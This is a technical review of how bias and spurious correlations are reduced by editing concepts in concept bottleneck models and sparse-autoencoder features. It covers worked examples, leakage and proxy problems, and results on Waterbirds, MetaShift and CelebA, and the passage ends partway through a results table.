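# Reducing Bias by Editing Concepts Inside Interpretable Models

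## What it means to edit a concept, and how bias is measured

Concept editing changes how a machine-learning model makes decisions by changing its internal representation of a property that people can name. The property might be "webbed feet" in a bird classifier, or "necktie" in a model that recognises what people in photographs are doing. In this literature, a *concept* is such a property together with the number, or direction in a space of numbers, that represents it inside the model and that someone can read and change. A *concept intervention* changes the concept's value or removes its influence, for one input or for all of them, to change the prediction.

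Researchers use these edits to reduce bias because a trained model relies on whatever separates the labels in its training data, whether or not it is a good reason for the prediction. If most ducks in the training photographs are swimming on ponds, water helps to predict "duck", and the classifier will probably rely on it. Water is then a *spurious attribute*, a property that goes with the label in the training data but is not a valid reason for the prediction. It stops being useful when the ducks are on land. A *protected attribute* is a personal characteristic, such as race or gender, that should not influence the decision. Gender may continue to predict employers' decisions for as long as employers discriminate, but using it would still be wrong (and often illegal).

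Developers usually address both problems by rebalancing the training data or changing the training procedure. Editing is meant to be more direct, because the developer finds the model's representation of water or gender and switches it off. How well this works depends on what else in the model encodes the same information.

### Models built around concepts

A *concept bottleneck model* (CBM) has two parts and computes

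label = h(g(x)).

The input x might be the pixels of a photograph. The first part, g, scores each concept on a fixed list, and the second part, h, predicts the label from those scores alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, applied this older design to modern deep learning and tested it on two tasks. One model graded arthritis in knee X-rays using ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The other distinguished 200 species of birds using 112 yes-or-no attributes of wings, beaks and other features. Both models were about as accurate as ordinary networks. On the X-rays, the CBM's root-mean-square error was 0.418 on a scale from 0 to 3, against 0.441 for the ordinary network. On the birds, the CBM got 19.9% of photographs wrong and the ordinary network 17.5%.

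Those figures come from *joint* training, which fits g and h together by minimising the label error plus a weighted concept error. Koh and colleagues also tried training h on the true concept labels (*independent* training) and on the outputs of a finished g (*sequential* training). The choice matters for editing because joint training can make a concept score less accurate as a measure of its concept if that helps to predict the label. When the concept error had too little weight, replacing the model's concept values with the true ones made the X-ray predictions slightly worse.

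In most later work h is a sparse linear layer, which for each class computes

score = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b,

with most of the weights w at zero. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, fit this layer with a penalty on large weights, so that a person can read off the few concepts that count towards a class. A large weight on "dog" in the class "table" is then visible as the mistake it is. This only helps if the scores mean what their names say, and a good overall accuracy is weak evidence for that. Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that when the concept list is long enough, a linear layer can approximately rebuild the original classifier from concept scores with random weights.

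The bottleneck can reduce reliance on spurious attributes even before anyone edits it. Koh and colleagues tested this by pasting each bird species onto its own kind of background in training and shuffling the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network got 62.7% of the birds wrong, and the jointly trained CBM got 48.2% wrong. They attribute the difference to many species sharing a concept such as "black wings", so that the concept appears against many backgrounds in training and is less tied to any one of them. They warn that an arbitrary list of concepts or a different shift need not give the same benefit. The concept scores were also less accurate, with an average error of 6.9% against 3.1% on the original photographs, which suggests that the background was affecting the output of g.

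### Where the concepts come from

Koh and colleagues relied on human labels, using radiologists' readings for the knees and crowd annotations for the birds. Such labels are expensive to collect, since a list of 112 concepts means 112 labels for every picture. They can also be unreliable. The bird annotations were so noisy that Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species and gave every bird of that species the same concepts. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) reviewed the ten datasets that CBM papers use most and found noisy, missing or subjective concept labels in every one.

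The alternative is to look for concepts in an existing network. For a given input, each layer of a network computes a vector of numbers, its *activation*. Yuksekgonul and colleagues collect 50 pairs of images with and without a concept, such as stripes, and fit a flat boundary between the two sets of activations. The vector v perpendicular to that boundary is the concept's direction. For a new image with activation a, the concept's score is ⟨a, v⟩/‖v‖², which measures how far a extends along v. The images that define "stripes" can come from a different dataset, so nobody has to label the training data with concepts.

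Text can replace even those example images. CLIP is a model that OpenAI trained on pairs of images and captions. Its image and text encoders produce vectors in the same space, where a picture lies close to a sentence that describes it. To score an image for "stripes", a developer takes the inner product of the image's vector and the word's vector, as *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) does with concept lists from a large language model. In experiments by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, text concepts raised accuracy on a task with 100 object classes from 52.0% to 60.0%, compared with 70.1% for the unrestricted model. They found CLIP less reliable on specialised concepts, such as the "blue-whitish veil" that dermatologists look for in skin lesions.

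Other models use pieces of images as their concepts. PIP-Net, which *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) compares to a scoring sheet, learns a set of typical patches, 768 of them in that paper's configuration. For each patch, PIP-Net scores how closely the best-matching spot in a new image resembles it, then adds up the scores using non-negative weights. The patches have no names, so someone has to look at examples of each one and decide whether it shows, for example, a beak or a bit of beach.

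A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that finds directions in another network's activations without being given a list of concepts. Its first layer turns an activation x into many strengths, fᵢ(x) = ReLU(uᵢ·x + bᵢ), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Its second layer rebuilds the activation as a constant plus a weighted sum of directions, x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x)dᵢ. Each unit i is called a *feature*, with direction dᵢ and strength fᵢ(x). Training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty on the strengths, which pushes nearly all of them to zero for any given input. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 features were active for each token (a word or piece of a word), and many features responded to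 something nameable, such as the Golden Gate Bridge.

SAE features can also serve as the concepts in a concept bottleneck. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) trains an SAE on CLIP's image vectors, names the features by matching them to words, and fits a classifier on top. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) instead names the features with a language model that can see images. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, describe most of these methods with one formula, in which they differ mainly in where the concept directions come from. The same edits therefore apply to all the methods it covers.

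The directions are not equally trustworthy. Rocchi and colleagues stress that small changes in an SAE's size or training can give a very different set of features that rebuilds the activations about as well. The commentary to *Methodological disaster zone*, a song from June 2026 about quarrels in interpretability research, adds that the usual penalty is the same whether a concept is held in one feature or split across several, so deleting "the gender feature" may remove only part of the model's concept of gender. The rebuilding is also incomplete. In the SAEs of Templeton and colleagues, it accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations, and editing a feature does not change the rest. SAEs may not even be necessary, since *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model's own neurons are just as sparse a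 set of building blocks.

### Four ways to edit a concept

**Correcting one value for one input.** A radiologist sees that the "bone spur" in an X-ray is really an artefact, overwrites the score, and lets h recompute the grade. When Koh and colleagues replaced just two of the ten concept values with the radiologists' readings, the error fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, extended this to ordinary networks. They first train a probe q, a small model that reads concepts off an activation z. For a corrected set of concepts c′ they then search for a new activation z′ that minimises

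λ · loss(q(z′), c′) + distance(z, z′),

so that z′ agrees with the correction and stays close to where it started. The number λ sets the balance between those aims.

**Removing a concept for all inputs.** Yuksekgonul and colleagues set the concept's weight in h to zero for one class, so the concept no longer affects that class's score for any image. The equivalent for an SAE feature is *ablation*, which holds the feature's strength at zero while the model runs.

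**Resetting to a neutral value.** Here the concept takes the same constant for every input, for instance its average over the data. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the recipe for an SAE feature. They compute what the SAE fails to rebuild, set the feature's strength to a chosen value α, rebuild the activation, and add the unexplained remainder back. Because the SAE's second layer is linear, all of this boils down to

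x′ = x + (α − f(x))d.

With α = 0 this is ablation, and with α at the average it is a reset.

**Steering** adds a fixed multiple of the concept's direction, x′ = x + βd, to strengthen or weaken the concept. Jørgensen and Hansen call their own method "feature steering" even though it fixes a value, whereas *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for controlling language models, lists adding a vector and fixing a value as separate techniques. Steering shifts all inputs by the same amount, so any differences between a man's application and a woman's remain, whereas a reset makes all inputs equal along the concept's direction. If a linear layer follows, steering only moves every score up or down together. It can do more only when the later layers are nonlinear, as in a language model. Even there, SAE features have been a fairly weak way to control text. *AxBench* found that simple baselines outperformed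 them, and Jørgensen and Hansen, who chose their features more carefully, got much better results that still fell short of putting the request in the prompt.

All four edits change what the model computes, not the world, as Koh and colleagues state explicitly. Lowering the "swelling" score shows how the model would grade a knee with less swelling, but not whether reducing real swelling would improve the joint.

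### A worked example with two misplaced birds

Take a CBM with two concepts, feet and water, each scored from 0 to 1. "Feet" stands for webbed feet and "water" for water in the background. The last layer computes

score = feet + 1.5 × water − 1.2,

and a positive score means "waterbird". The set-up imitates Waterbirds, a standard benchmark that sorts birds into waterbirds and landbirds against backgrounds of land or water. A waterbird on water, with concept scores (0.9, 0.9), gets 1.05, and a landbird on land, with (0.1, 0.1), gets −0.95. Both are right. A waterbird on land (0.9, 0.1) gets −0.15 and a landbird on water (0.1, 0.9) gets 0.25, and both are wrong.

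Suppose an expert corrects the concepts for the misplaced birds. The waterbird on land has webbed feet and no water behind it, so its corrected values are (1, 0) and its score becomes −0.2. The landbird on water becomes (0, 1) and scores 0.3. Both scores are now slightly further from the right answer than before, because the detectors were already working well. The error comes from the weight of 1.5 on water, which correcting concept values doesn't change. The expert could enter a false value for water to get one bird classified correctly, but the same weight would apply to the next bird on the wrong background. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) make this point about shortcuts in general, arguing that edits to single inputs fix surface errors but the same flaw returns with new samples. Yuksekgonul and colleagues developed edits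 to the whole model for the same reason.

Setting water to 0 for all inputs gives the landbird on water −1.1, which is right, but leaves the waterbird on land wrong at −0.3. The waterbird on water, which the model used to classify correctly, now gets −0.3 as well. The threshold of 1.2 suited scores that included an average of 0.75 from water, and without that contribution no bird reaches it. Setting water to its average of 0.5 keeps the contribution but makes it the same for every input. The two waterbirds then get 0.45 and the two landbirds −0.35, so all four are right. Any value between about 0.2 and 0.73 would do, and setting water to 0 and lowering the threshold would work equally well.

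The correction depends on the feet detector responding only to feet. Suppose it also responds to the background and outputs feet + (water − 0.5). The waterbird on land now has a feet score of 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, and the landbird on water has 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. With the water concept reset to 0.5, both birds get 0.05. No threshold or choice of weights can separate them, because h receives the same inputs for both after the edit.

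| Bird | Unedited | Concepts corrected | Water set to 0 | Water set to 0.5 | Water set to 0.5, leaky feet detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 1.05 | 1.30 | −0.30 | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| Waterbird on land | −0.15 | −0.20 | −0.30 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Landbird on water | 0.25 | 0.30 | −1.10 | −0.35 | 0.05 |
| Landbird on land | −0.95 | −1.20 | −1.10 | −0.35 | −0.75 |

Steering would not have fixed the original model either, because subtracting a constant from the water score lowers all four totals by the same amount and leaves the landbird on water 0.4 above the waterbird on land.

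### Concept leakage

The fault in that feet detector is *concept leakage*, which is information in a concept's score beyond the concept it is named for. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, expresses it using mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. If Cᵢ is a true concept, Ĉᵢ is the model's score for it and Y is the label, the score leaks about another concept Cⱼ when I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ), and about the label when I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y). If the four kinds of bird are equally common, real feet carry no information about the background, while the leaky feet score carries half a bit.

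High concept accuracy does not rule out leakage, as *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) notes. That paper measures leakage by how much better the model's concept scores predict the label than the true concepts do. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) similarly measures how much more accurate a model is than the best possible predictor that uses the true concepts. Both measures would miss the leakage in the feet detector, because true feet already identify every bird and the detector's scores cannot improve on that. Anyone who wants to edit out an attribute should test the remaining scores for information about that attribute, regardless of how well they predict the label.

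Leaks are likely wherever the concept list is incomplete. If telling two species apart takes a detail that is not on the list, training favours encoding that detail in the scores for other concepts. Some designs deliberately let information bypass the concepts. Yuksekgonul and colleagues offer a hybrid version of their model that does this with an extra predictor to recover lost accuracy, and editing the concept layer does not change that predictor.

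Espinosa Zarlenga argues against trying to eliminate leakage, since a leak-free model with an incomplete list of concepts will often be inaccurate. In this account, leakage is benign if the model stays accurate and still improves when someone corrects its concepts, which can be achieved by training the model to predict well with all its concepts set to their true values. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, accept that leakage can be useful but prove that the proposed conditions for benign leakage are too weak. A model can meet one of the two conditions exactly and the other as closely as desired, and a correction can still raise its expected error by any amount. Training on fully corrected concepts also doesn't prevent predictions from getting worse when someone corrects only a few concepts, as people do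 in practice. They therefore add a training penalty for each further correction that makes the prediction worse.

This argument is about predicting the label, while a bias edit has to make the deleted concept unavailable to the model. A necktie score that also carries gender could pass every test for benign leakage and still leave gender available after someone deletes the gender concept. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that shortcuts and unfairness are legitimate worries but sets them aside as problems of neural networks in general. They are the main worry for anyone editing a model to make it fairer, and researchers have measured leakage in an action recogniser where gender was the concern.

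### Proxies

Even if no score leaks, an edit can still fail because of a *proxy*, a permitted concept that carries information about a spurious or protected attribute. For example, an applicant whose CV accurately lists a career break is more likely to be a woman. This correlation exists in the world, so a better detector will not remove it.

This is why dropping the protected attribute does not make a model blind to it. Imagine that past recruiters rated applicants by skill and took half a point off for women:

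rating = skill − 0.5 × woman.

A developer deletes the gender column and trains a model to predict these ratings from everything else. If skill itself is no clue to gender, the best available prediction is

skill − 0.5 × P(woman | everything else).

With the attribute removed, the model uses its best guess at it instead. Suppose a quarter of applicants have had a career break, and that 80% of those are women, compared with 40% of the others. The model will take 0.4 off for a career break and 0.2 off for none, so a man with a career break loses more than a woman without one. On average, women lose 0.28 and men 0.22, which shrinks the gap from 0.5 to 0.06. The edit therefore mostly succeeds when there is a single weak proxy. But a real application also contains a first name, a choice of college, hobbies and a way of writing. As these clues accumulate, the guess approaches certainty and the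 gap climbs back towards 0.5.

Deleting a concept from a CBM and refitting the last layer on the same data has the same problem. Without refitting, the remaining concepts keep their weights and still pass on whatever information about the attribute they did before. Enouen and Galhotra give this as one of two reasons why removal is often not enough. The other is that a model that relied heavily on the removed concept may perform poorly without it, as in the example of the waterbirds that could no longer reach the threshold.

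### How to tell whether an edit has helped

Average accuracy is a poor measure of bias, because the people or birds that a biased model fails are usually a small part of the data. *Worst-group accuracy* is the lowest accuracy in any group, where each group is one combination of label and attribute. For example, a set of 1,000 photographs might have 475 waterbirds on water, 475 landbirds on land, 25 waterbirds on land and 25 landbirds on water. The unedited model is right on 95% of them but wrong on every bird in the two small groups, so its worst-group accuracy is zero. After the reset with the leaky detector, it is right on 97.5%, but its worst-group accuracy is still zero because it still gets every landbird on water wrong. The measure needs labels for the attribute, at least in the test data, and it can vary a lot by chance when the smallest group has only a few dozen members.

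*Bias amplification* is how much more a model's predictions reveal about gender than equally accurate predictions with random errors would. The comparison is necessary because true labels reveal gender too. If the women in a set of photographs are more often cooking and the men more often driving, even perfect predictions of the activity give some information about gender. To measure amplification, researchers train a second model to guess gender from the first model's predictions. They then corrupt the true labels at random until they are only as accurate as those predictions, and train another model to guess gender from them. If guesses from the predictions are right 70% of the time and guesses from the corrupted labels 64%, the amplification is six percentage points. Zero amplification means the model adds nothing to the imbalance in its data, though that imbalance may be large.

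The *gap under an attribute swap* is the change in the decision when only the attribute changes. For example, a tester submits the same CV under a man's name and a woman's name and compares the scores. In the bird example with the leaky detector, changing the water concept after the reset has no effect on the score, so the measured gap is zero. Repainting the background in the photograph still moves the score by 0.8, because the feet detector responds to the new background. Swapping the attribute in the input therefore reveals leaks that swapping the concept misses. Neither method detects a proxy that the tester leaves in place, such as a career break that stays in the CV when the name changes.

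Two further measures compare groups of people. *Demographic parity* requires the same rate of positive decisions in each group, whatever the true labels are. *Equalised odds* requires the same rate among people with the same true label, so that qualified men and women have equal chances of selection, and so do unqualified men and women. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women are qualified. A model that picks exactly the qualified applicants satisfies equalised odds but misses demographic parity by 20 percentage points. To select 50 of each, it would have to reject ten qualified men and accept ten unqualified women, which breaks equalised odds. This conflict is general, and the work on chest X-rays includes a proof. The choice between the measures depends largely on how far one trusts the labels. If "qualified" means that past recruiters approved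 of someone, equalised odds carries over any prejudice those recruiters had.

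## Removing background concepts from bird and object classifiers

Background scenery is a convenient first test for concept editing because everyone agrees that a classifier shouldn't call a bird a gull just because the photo shows a beach. Researchers can also control how often a background appears with a label, so they know in advance what the model should ignore. Most of the experiments use two image datasets, Waterbirds and MetaShift.

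### Two biased collections of images

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting cut-out birds onto photographs of land or water. Of its 4,795 training images, 3,498 show a landbird on land, 1,057 a waterbird on water, 184 a landbird on water, and 56 a waterbird on land. A model that used only the background would classify 95% of the training images correctly. In the test images, the background is unrelated to the type of bird, so the same model would be right about half the time.

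Liang and Zou (2022), in *MetaShift*, instead sorted ordinary photographs by what else is in the picture, so that "dog with frisbee" and "dog indoors" are separate sets. Researchers have combined these sets into several different biased training sets. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained classifiers for five kinds of object on pictures in which, for example, every picture of a table also showed a dog. Enouen and Galhotra used a cat-or-dog task in which the cats are mostly indoors and the dogs mostly outdoors. *HSFM* (2026), a paper on a new training method, uses training pictures of cats on sofas and beds and dogs on benches and bikes, and test pictures of both animals near shelves. MetaShift scores therefore can't be compared across papers. The labels are also unreliable. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for steering image models, left MetaShift out because some pictures lacked the animal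 or object named in their label.

Such a task gets harder as mismatched pictures become rarer. Liang and Zou trained ordinary networks on 3,000 photographs of indoor cats and outdoor dogs, plus a few mismatched ones. Worst-group accuracy fell from 72.2% with 13% mismatched pictures to 45.2% with 1%.

### Early experiments with pruning

Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported an early success in editing a whole model with the design now known as Post-hoc CBM. They trained it on ten biased versions of MetaShift, then pruned the concept they knew to be spurious, for instance by setting the weight of "dog" in the class "table" to zero. Pruning raised average accuracy from 65.6% to 68.6%. Accuracy reached 75.0% when they also scaled up the class's remaining positive weights to keep the total positive weight the same. For example, if "dog" had a weight of 3 and the other positive weights added up to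 6, each of the others would grow by half.

About two-thirds of the gain therefore came from the rescaling. Cutting a large positive weight tends to lower a class's score on every image, as zeroing the water concept did in the earlier example, and rescaling partly offsets this. Fine-tuning on photographs from the test distribution did better still, at 85.9%. The hybrid version gained 5.8 points from the edit instead of 9.3, probably because its extra predictor still contained information about the dog.

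Someone fixing a real model would not know which concept to cut. In a second experiment, 30 machine-learning researchers and practitioners edited nine models without being told what was wrong with the training data. For each model, they saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class and chose which to prune. They cut three or four concepts per model and took 34 seconds on average. Accuracy on the affected class rose from 62.0% to 71.9%, while cutting the same number of concepts at random lowered it to 60.4%. All 30 volunteers improved average accuracy across the nine models, though only eight improved every model.

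Midavaine, Cánez Ildefonso and colleagues (2024) could not repeat this result in *[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*. They largely confirmed that the models are accurate, but pruning the known spurious concept raised accuracy only from 86.37% to 86.39%, and rescaling gave no further gain. In their own user study, pruning the concepts participants chose lowered accuracy from 82.2% to 73.3%, slightly below the result of random pruning. Their unedited models were about 20 points more accurate than those in the original study, so the models probably relied less on the shortcut and had less to gain from editing. Midavaine and colleagues also had to fill in missing code and details, so the two set-ups may differ in other ways.

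In *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026) found that pruning without rescaling lowered a linear CBM's accuracy from 85.0% to 78.1% over six MetaShift scenarios. In one scenario, beds appeared with cats in the training images and with dogs in the test images. The model recognised 78% of the test beds before pruning and none afterwards. Bénard and colleagues conclude that it had relied entirely on cats, which seems too strong, since it had recognised most of the beds with dogs. More probably, the "cat" score was fairly high for dogs too, and without it "bed" could no longer outscore the other four classes. Their own model replaces the weighted sum with a sum of curves fitted by boosted decision trees, and its accuracy fell by only 1.7 points on average.

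### How CBDebug changes the training data

In Enouen and Galhotra's method, CBDebug, the user only marks concepts as spurious. CBDebug prunes those concepts, uses their scores to rebalance the training data, and then retrains the model.

The method first runs every training image through the original model and records the scores for the marked concepts. If someone has marked "beach" and "forest", each image gets two scores, which are used in place of background labels that nobody collected.

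Next comes *permutation weighting*, a technique that Arbour, Dimmery and Sondhi introduced for causal inference in *Permutation Weighting* (2019). CBDebug lists the pairs (v, y), where v holds an image's background scores and y is its label. It makes a second list by shuffling the labels at random, so that waterbirds there are no more likely than landbirds to have a high beach score. A classifier then learns to tell which list a pair came from. If η is its estimated probability that the pair came from the shuffled list, the image gets the weight

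u = η / (1 − η).

To see why this helps, write p(v, y) for how common a pair is in the real data. After shuffling, the same pair has frequency p(v)p(y). With lists of equal length, the best possible classifier gives

η = p(v)p(y) / (p(v)p(y) + p(v, y)),

and therefore u = p(v)p(y) / p(v, y). Multiplying the real frequencies by these weights leaves p(v)p(y), which means that the background no longer predicts the label.

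Waterbirds has exact background labels, so CBDebug's weights can be compared with the ideal ones. The 4,795 training images include 1,113 waterbirds and 3,554 land backgrounds, but only 56 waterbirds on land, so the ideal weight for a waterbird on land is 1,113 × 3,554 / (4,795 × 56), or about 14.7. The table compares the ideal weights with the average weights that Enouen and Galhotra report for one randomly chosen user.

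| | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 3,498 | 184 | 56 | 1,057 |
| Ideal weight | 0.8 | 5.2 | 14.7 | 0.3 |
| CBDebug's average weight | 1.1 | 2.9 | 7.1 | 0.6 |

CBDebug's weights reduce the link between bird type and background, but not by enough. In the weighted data, about 39% of waterbirds are on land, up from 5%, compared with 88% of landbirds, down from 95%. Ideal weights would make both shares 74%. The background therefore remains a useful clue, though a much weaker one, presumably because the method estimates it from a handful of noisy concept scores. The method's advantage is that it works directly with several continuous scores at once, whereas methods that balance groups need someone to sort the images into groups first.

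Very uneven weights can make training unstable, because a few images count for so much. CBDebug therefore also alters some images, mostly those with low weights, such as waterbirds on water. It subtracts each weight from the largest one, rescales the results to run from 0 to 1, and squares them to get the probability of altering each image. For PIP-Net, it pastes in patches that show the marked concepts. For Post-hoc CBM, it blends the photograph with a synthetic picture of a marked concept, weighting them 75% and 25%. A photograph of a duck on a lake might get a faint overlay of bamboo but keep the label "waterbird".

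The retraining updates all of PIP-Net but only the last layer of Post-hoc CBM, so Post-hoc CBM's concept scores do not change. If its "olive crown" concept also responds to green scenery, retraining can lower the concept's weight but cannot make it detect crowns better.

### What six users' edits achieved

Six computer science graduate students marked the concepts to remove. Enouen and Galhotra had trained each model three times from different random starting points, and two students edited each copy. PIP-Net's concepts have no names, so the students looked at the ten image patches that most activated each one. For Post-hoc CBM, they read the names of the concepts the model used. On Waterbirds, pairs of students agreed on 97.9% of PIP-Net's concepts but only 51.4% of Post-hoc CBM's, possibly because Post-hoc CBM's vocabulary includes textures such as "lacelike" and "porous", which could describe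 either plumage or scenery.

The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, with standard deviations over the six sessions (or over the three training runs for the unedited models). For the reweighting and alteration rows, Enouen and Galhotra used only the named part of CBDebug.

| | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift | Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
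| Unedited | 71.9 ± 2.7 | 52.4 ± 2.0 | 25.8 ± 3.0 | 84.5 ± 2.2 |
| Concepts removed | 74.4 ± 2.2 | 55.0 ± 2.6 | 13.9 ± 15.8 | 73.9 ± 15.0 |
| Removed, then ordinary retraining | 72.5 ± 1.0 | 53.3 ± 2.1 | 33.2 ± 6.4 | 84.4 ± 2.7 |
| Reweighting only | 74.2 ± 4.8 | 56.1 ± 1.3 | 55.6 ± 15.2 | 87.3 ± 1.8 |
| Altered images only | 75.5 ± 2.9 | 55.6 ± 3.3 | 25.9 ± 11.4 | 86.3 ± 4.5 |
| CBDebug | 79.4 ± 4.3 | 57.3 ± 3.1 | 51.9 ± 16.2 | 89.3 ± 1.3 |

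CBDebug improved worst-group accuracy in all four columns. Average accuracy also rose, slightly in three columns and from 63.5% to 73.6% for Post-hoc CBM on Waterbirds. Reweighting alone did about as well there, with 55.6% for the worst group and 80.0% on average. The worst-group difference from CBDebug's 51.9% means little, given spreads of 15 or 16 points over six sessions. The similar results suggest that most of the benefit for that model came from the new weights. If so, the students' marks were useful mainly as an easy way to find training images with misleading backgrounds. Enouen and Galhotra did not test reweighting without also deleting the concepts, so it is unclear whether the deletion contributed anything.

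The choice of model mattered more than the choice of edit. Even after CBDebug, Post-hoc CBM was 20 points worse than unedited PIP-Net on Waterbirds, but on MetaShift, unedited Post-hoc CBM was 27 points better than edited PIP-Net.

### Why removal alone can hurt

Removing the marked concepts improved PIP-Net slightly and made Post-hoc CBM much worse. Enouen and Galhotra think this is because PIP-Net uses roughly 100 to 200 concepts and Post-hoc CBM only 10 to 30. The penalty that keeps Post-hoc CBM's list short favours a few strong predictors, which on Waterbirds include "harbor", "lake", "forest" and "tree". Bird features that would have been nearly as useful get no weight, so they can't replace the background concepts when those are removed.

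The remaining concepts may also favor one class. Bénard and colleagues removed background concepts from their boosted-tree model on a version of Waterbirds whose training set has no birds on mismatched backgrounds. The edited model classified most birds as landbirds. It was right on 97.7% of landbirds on water, but on only 36.1% of waterbirds on water and 11.7% of waterbirds on land. Adjusting the classification threshold might have corrected some of these errors without further training. Enouen and Galhotra's comparisons don't include that adjustment, so they can't distinguish a poor threshold from a lack of information about birds.

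For a linear CBM, Bénard and colleagues report an odder result of 100% accuracy on both matched groups and 0% on both mismatched ones. These figures fit a model that sorts birds purely by background. Bénard and colleagues instead explain that the model had no information left to use, but such a model would give every image the same label and so get one of the mismatched groups entirely right. The table probably contains a mistake, unless the remaining bird concepts leaked the background almost perfectly.

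### Why removed backgrounds come back

Removal can leave a model with too few useful concepts, but retraining it on the original data without the removed concepts helped little, and for PIP-Net it reversed most of the gain from removal. In Post-hoc CBM, other background concepts entered the lists of most important concepts. After the students had removed the scenery concepts and the last layer was refitted, "water" appeared among the top five concepts for waterbirds and "bamboo" among those for landbirds. On MetaShift, "bedroom" replaced "bookcase" in the list for cats.

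The students could not prevent this, because they saw only the concepts the first model was using. The full vocabulary has hundreds of entries, including "river", "sand" and "palm", and using them still helps a model on 95% of the training images. With CBDebug, the top concepts for waterbirds became "duck-like body", "hooked seabird beak" and three orange body parts, with no scenery among them.

Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues had run into the same problem with models that use image patches as concepts. In *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (2022) they propose ProtoPDebug, which keeps a set of forbidden patches. When a user rejects a concept, ProtoPDebug cuts out the offending piece of the image and adds it to the set. It then retrains the model with an extra penalty,

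forgetting loss = average over classes of max act(p, f),

where act(p, f) measures how strongly a learned patch p responds to a forbidden patch f, and the maximum is over all such pairs for the class. A second term rewards the model for keeping patches that the user has approved.

This worked well when there was a single, obvious shortcut. Bontempelli and colleagues put coloured squares on the training pictures of three bird species, and after one correction per square the model performed as well as one trained on clean pictures. A rival method that needs the irrelevant pixels marked in each picture did not reach that level even with every training picture marked. Natural backgrounds were harder to correct. On five species with strongly misleading scenery, the model first used tree branches to recognise one of them, and once the user had forbidden the branches, it started using a chain instead.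 After two rounds of corrections the user had nothing left to reject, and the average F1 score, which accounts for both missed birds and false alarms, had risen from 0.56 to 0.62.

In Enouen and Galhotra's comparison, ProtoPDebug left PIP-Net's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds at 71.6%, no better than the unedited model. This is a harsh test, because they ran it after one round of feedback, whereas Bontempelli and colleagues kept going until the user was satisfied. Still, the penalty blocks only particular patches. Scenery and label remain linked in the training data, so the model can learn the same shortcut from other patches. Hu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Editable Concept Bottleneck Models*, avoid retraining by estimating how it would change the model. If the data are biased, an accurate estimate would presumably bring the shortcut back too.

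Removing all scenery from the vocabulary is not enough either. Bénard and colleagues retrained their linear CBM using only the bird concepts from Enouen and Galhotra's list, which raised accuracy on waterbirds on land from 22.1% to 35.2%. The model still got nearly two-thirds of them wrong, even though it had no background concepts to rely on. Some bird concepts may be hard for CLIP to detect, and others may respond to the scenery, which is the concept leakage seen in the earlier example. Ordinary retraining made "green primary color" one of the top concepts for landbirds, and CLIP scores the whole picture, so a forest background could raise the score for that concept.

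Concept names are an unreliable guide to what the scores measure. After CBDebug, both "long whiskers" and "short whiskers" counted towards "cat", which suggests that CLIP detected whiskers but not their length. Byrman et al. (2025), in *Revisiting Discover-Then-Name Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that many of the concepts discovered by that design don't match their names. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Bénard and colleagues deleted 13 concepts with plainly irrelevant names from a linear CBM, such as "fender" for dogs and "gymnastic apparatus" for trucks, and accuracy fell from 96.4% to 85.1%. A user who edits by name can therefore delete a concept the model needs and keep one that encodes the background.

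### Hair colour, skin lesions and automated feedback

Enouen and Galhotra also replaced the students with GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI language model, which judged whether each concept name was spurious and marked more concepts than the students had. On Waterbirds, removing the marked concepts cut Post-hoc CBM's worst-group accuracy to 2.5%, and CBDebug raised it to 58.3 ± 6.0%, so the model's judgments worked at least as well as the students'. On MetaShift, CBDebug reached 87.5 ± 2.8%.

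Because they didn't need volunteers, the researchers could add CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. The task was to tell blond from dark hair, and the spurious attribute was gender, because few of the men are blond. The original model used "female face" as evidence for blond hair and "male face" as evidence for dark hair.

| Post-hoc CBM on CelebA | Average accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
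|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 76.2 ± 0.8 | 8.7 ± 0.9 |
| Concepts removed | 19.9 ± 9.1 | 6.5 ± 9.1 |
| Removed, then ordinary retraining | 79.9 ± 0.9 | 22.2 ± 5.9 |
| Reweighting only | 73.9 ± 5.4 | 53.3 ± 5.3 |
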